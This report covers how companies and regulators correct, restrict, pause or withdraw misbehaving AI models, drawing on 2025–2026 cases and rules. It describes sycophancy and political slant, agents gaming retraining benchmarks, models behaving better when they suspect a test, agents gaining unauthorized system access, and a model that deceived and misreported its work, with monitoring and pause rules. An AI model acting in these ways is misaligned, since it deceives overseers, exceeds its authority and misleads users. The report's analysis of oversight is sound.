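| Instruction change | The text before each conversation | Hours | The model may not follow the text, and developers who build on the model need not use it |
| Rollback | The weights, back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | It restores the earlier version's faults and loses the update's improvements |
| Retraining | The weights, to a new state | Days in experiments, often the next release for a commercial model | It can damage other abilities, worsen another fault, or work only in situations like those in training |

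### Changing the standing instructions

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally reactivated old instructions. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that Grok then praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new instructions.

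xAI traced the fault to a text, so deleting the text was a sensible cure. But the same instructions might have had less effect on a different model. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. He added that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Instruction changes therefore work fast in both directions. Two months earlier, xAI had blamed an unauthorized edit to the instructions when Grok kept raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

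xAI made a second correction within about a week. When users asked Grok 4, its newest model, for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found that xAI had added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". The instruction countered a behavior that came from how the model reasoned about itself, and the behavior could return wherever the instruction was missing.

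Instructions can considerably reduce political slant. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. According to Stanford GSB, a small change to the prompt led many of the models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Anthropic reports that its system prompt substantially affects Claude's answers, though it does not consider the method foolproof.

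Anthropic's instructions do not necessarily reach everyone who uses its models. Other businesses build products on the models through a developer connection, or API, and Anthropic does not require them to follow its political standards. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used APIs to ask two other companies' models about nearly 500 US election races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same request.

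OpenAI replied that most people use the consumer app, so the test did not reflect their experience. That is a fair point about typical use, but Parikh found that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and produce largely the same recommendations. The safeguards, whether instructions or something else, had kept the models from expressing a preference but had not removed it.

### Restoring an earlier version

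On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

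OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each seemed beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

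A rollback does not depend on this explanation being right. OpenAI could restore the old version first and study the cause afterwards, whereas retraining against the wrong cause might have achieved nothing. The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved, including its use of fresher data. The restored version probably still had some sycophancy, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and instructions in addition to the rollback.

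A company can roll back only the copies it controls. Once it releases a model's weights publicly, users can keep running the faulty version. Marketing AI Institute reports that a speaker named Roetzer raised this problem about the GPT-4o case.

### How retraining works

Developers usually retrain a model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score its answers and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for what it calls character training, which rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is to discuss politics so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

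In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning as a way to correct political bias and sycophancy. Their automated agent starts from one example of bad conduct and generates many requests likely to provoke it, along with harmless requests that look similar. Without the harmless requests, a model trained to resist misleading users might also refuse to admit its real mistakes, and one trained to present several views might hedge on plain facts. The agent mixes both kinds of request with ordinary training material and adjusts the proportions over repeated runs.

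Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, improved on benchmarks the researchers had not generated themselves. Its political neutrality score rose from 45.7 to 70.4 percent, and its rate of sycophancy fell from 68 to 42 percent. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The same study compared retraining with a lighter measure, similar to an instruction change, which put 20 examples of good conduct into the prompt and left the weights alone. With the examples, the model still failed 35 percent of the time on sycophancy requests of a kind held back from training, compared with 5.3 percent after retraining. But the researchers generated those requests themselves, and on the outside benchmark the retrained model failed 42 percent of the time. Although the two tests may differ in difficulty, a developer who published only the lower figure would make the correction look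 far more complete than it was.

### Retraining by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Anthropic on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and revealing private information. The paper's other published title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than the evidence supports, because the experiment covered only faults that existing tests can measure.

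For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and one further benchmark for each fault was hidden from them entirely.

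The researchers measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that moves from 40 to 70 percent closes half its gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. This discouraged the agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

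According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The retrained models outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, the retrained models improved on almost every fault. When the agents worked against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

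The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. Chen and colleagues accept that this comparison favours the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

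In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual training in good conduct. Within about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Of the study's experiments, this one came closest to testing a commercial system. It measured only the ten chosen faults, which did not include political bias.

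### New faults and how long corrections last

Retraining a model to correct one fault can damage its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues applied the training settings that suited Qwen to another small model, Llama 3.1, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46 to 12 percent. Their agent avoided this by using ordinary material for 85 percent of the training and targeting the fault with only 15 percent, but the failure rate then fell by little more than two percentage points.

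Correcting one fault can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that consistency training, a published remedy for sycophancy, can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. They therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together, and they rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. But they checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

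They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. This is a serious gap because companies keep training their models, and later training can undo a correction without anyone intending it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and by its own account the April update weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy.

Anthropic reported that its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It dealt with this largely by changing Claude's instructions and said it was working on a training fix for later releases. As in OpenAI's case, the quick change to the instructions came first and the slower change to the weights was left for later, but Anthropic kept the new models in service.

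Automated retraining also adds the risk that a fix only appears to work. The researchers in Chen's study flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some had imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded all 39, which were easier to catch because the agents tended to reveal the attempts in their written reasoning. The position paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a harder problem. When people cannot easily judge the research, it can contain systematic errors that neither they nor the agents notice, and a company would wrongly believe it had fixed its model.

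### Measuring political even-handedness

Developers have repeatedly measured how evenly their models treat the two sides of US politics. Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, and it published an automated version of its test that November. The test uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing viewpoints, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Another AI model judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The first automated version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

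| Published | Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| | Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The October figure comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the judging model or the margin of error for the new run. It also ran 36 pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judging model from outside Anthropic rated the answers even-handed in 34 to 36 of them.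 That is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 95 percent from 99 percent.

The rise from about 95 to 99 percent cannot show which measure worked, because Anthropic both trains its models to be even-handed and instructs them to be, and each new model differs from the last in many other ways. The scores also depend partly on which model does the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human raters. They disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

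OpenAI designed a different test, which it describes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judging model looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's anger or slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
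- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing a political question without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones, especially when the wording was strongly liberal.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Real conversations are better evidence than test questions, but the percentage covers all answers, including those unrelated to politics. The rate among answers to political questions must be higher, and OpenAI did not publish it.

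### Conduct under test and conduct in use

All the retraining results so far come from tests, and a model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this possibility. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming in a test. In more than 180 situations unlike those in its training, the model's rate of covert action was 0.4 percent, down from 13 percent before.

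The reduction is large, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became rarer as it increased and more common as it decreased. They concluded that awareness could explain at least part of the improvement. The training may have taught the model to follow the rules, to notice when someone was checking, or some of each, and the 0.4 percent figure is not enough to tell which.

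A model's reasoning does not always show whether it has recognized a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it does not say so. He agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting results much, but expected later models to recognize tests more often and mention it less. When Chen and colleagues retrained the early Opus 4.8, they guarded against this by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of tests.

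The best check is to observe a system in ordinary use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers did this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory had been on.

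With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers call the shift subtle because it lay in what the answers emphasized. Tests run through the developer interface (API) cannot detect it, because the model there has no information about the user. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice.

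The researchers repeated the exercise with 167 users about a week after the election. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the election, 78 percent of its answers on voting advice cited Democracy Works, the voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

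One explanation is that OpenAI had put special safeguards in place for the election and then removed them. Another is that the researchers now asked whom the user *should have* voted for, and a question about a finished election may not trigger the same caution. They describe the results as preliminary, and naming the candidate who best fits a user's stated priority may not break OpenAI's rules. But the change took less than two weeks, and a company that tested a model only before release would have missed it.

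## Restricting, pausing and withdrawing AI systems

Until a company corrects a faulty model, it can limit who uses the model or what the model may do, suspend its use, stop training it, or take it out of service. OpenAI and Anthropic between them took all of these measures in 2026, mostly voluntarily. Outside authorities can also order some of these measures, as the US government did in June 2026.

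### Restricting a capability

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model. The company's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

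- The model can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI released Astra that month but limited its advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted security teams for defensive work. Selected organizations received the general version first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The general version refuses to write demonstration attacks, and business customers cannot use it until an administrator switches it on (The Next Web, 2026). It refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

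OpenAI imposed these limits because of Astra's capabilities, not because it had found that the model misbehaved. In July, AI agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. When OpenAI then simulated similar conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

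OpenAI warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and even long tasks unrelated to security, more often than it ultimately intends. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests designed to get past its refusals, so about one in twelve succeeded at that stage. OpenAI therefore also relies on further monitoring.

### Suspending use and restoring it on conditions

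In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. While using it on a limited basis, staff noticed unwanted behaviour that the usual tests had missed. In one case they had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it published them on a public code-sharing site. The model had conflicting instructions, since the benchmark's instructions were for entrants to publish there.

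OpenAI suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company did before restoring it:

1. It built new tests from the failures that staff had observed.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a session instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.
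4. It made it easier for users to see what the model had done and to intervene.
5. It replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

The company then restored limited internal access and kept the monitoring. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

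The replay is useful evidence because it tested the safeguards on the kind of conduct that had caused the suspension, but it is not strong evidence because the set was small and the model does not always repeat an action when a session is replayed. OpenAI chose the tests, rated the remaining failures and decided that the model could return. As far as OpenAI's account shows, no outside body reviewed these decisions before access resumed.

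### Pausing training and testing

A model can do damage before its release, because developers give it tools and computer access while they train and test it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the tasks individually and resumed those that met its new security rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

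Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another on 4 August. The table lists the main pauses at both companies.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
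| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | Start moved from November to January |

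Anthropic attached conditions to resuming the outside tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must normally run each model in a sealed environment without internet access. They must also tell the model exactly what it may and may not touch, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic had taken a similar approach to its own training that April, when it froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty and restored those only after fixing them.

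OpenAI had to pause again in September, about three weeks after restarting its largest run, because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time the company had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in its research environments, and it fixed the ones they found.

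This second pause suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added over the summer were not sufficient. The later safeguards are harder to judge. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had corrected every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

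### Cancelling a release and shutting down a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

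Press accounts disagreed about whether OpenAI had shelved the model or only delayed it. The company's later actions are more consistent with dropping that version than with dropping the product. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and the next day described its earlier decision as a delay that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria. The public waited about seven weeks for a newer version. The release alone does not show that OpenAI corrected the faults in 6.1.

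Cancelling a release keeps a model from the public but doesn't stop it from causing harm while in use inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased one, according to Fortune (2026). The deactivation is the clearest case of a company taking a model out of service because of its conduct. OpenAI has not named the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the long-running model whose internal use the company had restored.

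By November, staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep some future models internal permanently or to stop training more advanced ones. Exame, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, adds that neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic argued that keeping a system internal does not eliminate the risk, and the Hugging Face case supports that argument.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining until January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News'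 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

No law required any of these pauses. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI decides which systems those are. Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Delays are also expensive, and Anthropic had become a listed company 11 days before the announcement. A company can still have good reasons to pause, including its reputation and its liability for damage, but its customers and neighbours cannot require it to.

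### A government order in June 2026

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled both in response, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after a partner reported a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

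The order required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers did not need a licence, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell American customers from foreign ones.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations, and four days later it lifted the controls. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went back only to vetted US organizations. Anthropic had considered the first version of Mythos too good at hacking for a broad release, so the continuing limit resembled its earlier policy.

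The episode lasted less than three weeks. It shows that a government can act quickly under a law written for another purpose, but such a law has no intermediate steps designed for AI. Anthropic had no set period to fix the alleged fault before losing its customers.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but argued that this should not become normal practice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

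### What the EU can order

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a sequence of powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strongest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 set out these steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself.
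2. It can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
3. It can request that the developer comply with its duties under the Act. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
4. It can request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
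5. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Ignoring a request is itself a ground for a fine, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, taking into account how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

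Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and recall takes back or disables copies that customers already have. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, the two have much the same effect, since the developer can switch off access. For a model whose weights anyone can download, a withdrawal would stop the developer's own distribution, but a recall would be almost impossible to enforce.

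Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Accounts of that year's pauses attribute them to the companies or the US government, which suggests the Commission has not yet ordered a restriction or withdrawal. A formal case would also take time, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the developer.

The Act would not have covered every case in 2026. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack may therefore have been outside these powers. The Act also does not require general-purpose models to be politically even-handed, so a chatbot that favoured one party would not break it for that reason alone. The Commission might still investigate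 if the slant was serious enough to pose a systemic risk.

### US procurement rules on bias

A company can, however, lose its US federal contracts if its AI model is politically slanted. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget published guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

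Agencies must put these principles into new contracts for language models. A vendor that breaks the terms has a "reasonable period to cure" the fault. If the vendor does not fix it in that time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the system out of service. The order does not define a reasonable period. A period long enough to change a system prompt could be too short for retraining.

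A breach could also be hard to prove. The order forbids developers from *intentionally* building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. If a model picks up a slant from its training data, that may not show that the developer intended it. A vendor could argue that the user prompted the judgment, as when Convovo's researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to pick election candidates.

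Ending a contract withdraws a system from one customer and leaves it available to everyone else. An agency may have other ways to exclude a supplier. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to do so in the other case, according to News Anyway. The designation did not rest on the rules about bias and did not come with the cure period those rules provide.

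### Orders to delete models

The most severe remedy that a US regulator has imposed is the deletion of a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used it several times between 2019 and 2023:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. The firm had already shut down.
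- In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures.
- In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on children's data that it had collected without their parents' consent. It also paid $1.5 million.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete images and the algorithms developed from them. Its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

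In the first three cases, the company was at fault for how it had obtained its data, and deletion stopped it from keeping the benefit. Rite Aid comes closer to an AI norm violation because its system treated people unfairly, but even there the FTC blamed the company for failing to take reasonable precautions.

Deletion is hard to justify for a model that merely behaves badly, because the company can often correct the fault and nobody can study a deleted model to find out what went wrong. These orders also concerned specialized systems. Deleting a general-purpose model because a small part of its training data was unlawful would destroy far more value than that data added.

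In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, from selling a service for generating customer reviews. The agency concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

### Deciding the measures in advance

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, made an early proposal for graded measures in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). They borrowed from cybersecurity, where organizations plan their response to an attack before it happens. Their toolkit for a model that proves dangerous after release has five main measures:

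- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or restricting particular capabilities or features
- prohibiting particular uses
- shutting the model down

They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to plan for restricting, pausing or withdrawing them, and tell business customers that they may take these measures. A hospital or bank that has built a service on a model needs a fallback if the developer suddenly restricts it. They acknowledged that developers largely cannot enforce the measures once they have published a model's weights.

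OpenAI's use of approved testers and restricted features for Astra in 2026 closely resembles the toolkit in *Deployment Corrections*. But that paper was mainly about released models, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, requires developers who sign its safety chapter to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and each developer sets its own limits, but the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

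Amodei wants US federal law to impose such duties. His November 2026 proposals, as UA.News describes them, would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These rules would cover the unreleased models that the AI Act largely leaves out. Anthropic has also adopted its own rule of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News.

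Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. These limits would restrict what companies build, whereas the other proposals mainly address what to do with a model once it exists.

OpenAI adopted the most precise trigger among these measures in August 2026. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default removes much of the temptation to let a costly run continue while staff investigate. The rule applies to reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing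 power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to generate their output. The rule also depends on employees to judge honestly whether an alarm is false, and Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine faults in training tasks as false alarms.

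## Which parts of judicial sanctioning carry over to AI systems

Developers and regulators can respond to a misbehaving AI system in several ways, from changing an instruction to withdrawing the system, but they have no settled method for choosing among them. Courts have an imperfect one for disciplining judges. Parts of it are useful for AI, and which parts depends on who receives the sanction.

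### Who receives the sanction

When a court suspends a judge without pay, the person who misbehaved also loses the income and can act differently on returning. With an AI system, these roles belong to different parties. The model produces the conduct, but the developer trained it and can change it. The deployer, the organization that offers the system to users, often adds its own instructions. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, but a bank that builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model is only a deployer.

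The model is a poor target for a sanction, partly because it is unclear what counts as one model. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contrasts a language model's fixed architecture with its billions of short-lived instances, which run on separate servers and can each take on different personas. Blame for past acts and promises about future ones assume an individual who persists over time. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might also escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to setting up a "phoenix company" to avoid an old company's liabilities. The paper suggests requiring some agents to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they cause.

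Punishing an AI system under criminal law would require giving it legal personhood, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers impractical. Current law mainly targets companies. The European Commission, for example, has powers over AI developers. Penalties of any kind are uncommon. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found punitive consequences in 114 documented AI incidents, about 11 percent of those it studied.

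A measure can change an AI system, cost its developer money, or do both. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o corrected the model but did not penalize it. A fine costs the developer money but leaves the model unchanged. Withdrawal removes the system and costs the developer revenue.

The measure should apply to whoever controls the cause. If the bank's instructions make its assistant favour one party, the bank should rewrite them. Retraining the underlying model would leave those instructions in place and affect every other customer using the model.

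### Which purposes of discipline still apply

Protecting the public justifies acting against a faulty AI system as much as against an unfit judge. It is also easier with AI, because a developer can test a corrected model before returning it to users, whereas Washington's supreme court had to guess whether Judge Flood would accept coaching. Public confidence matters too, because people who ask an assistant about politics need some reason to believe that it treats them fairly, and they don't get one from a company that corrects a slant without telling them.

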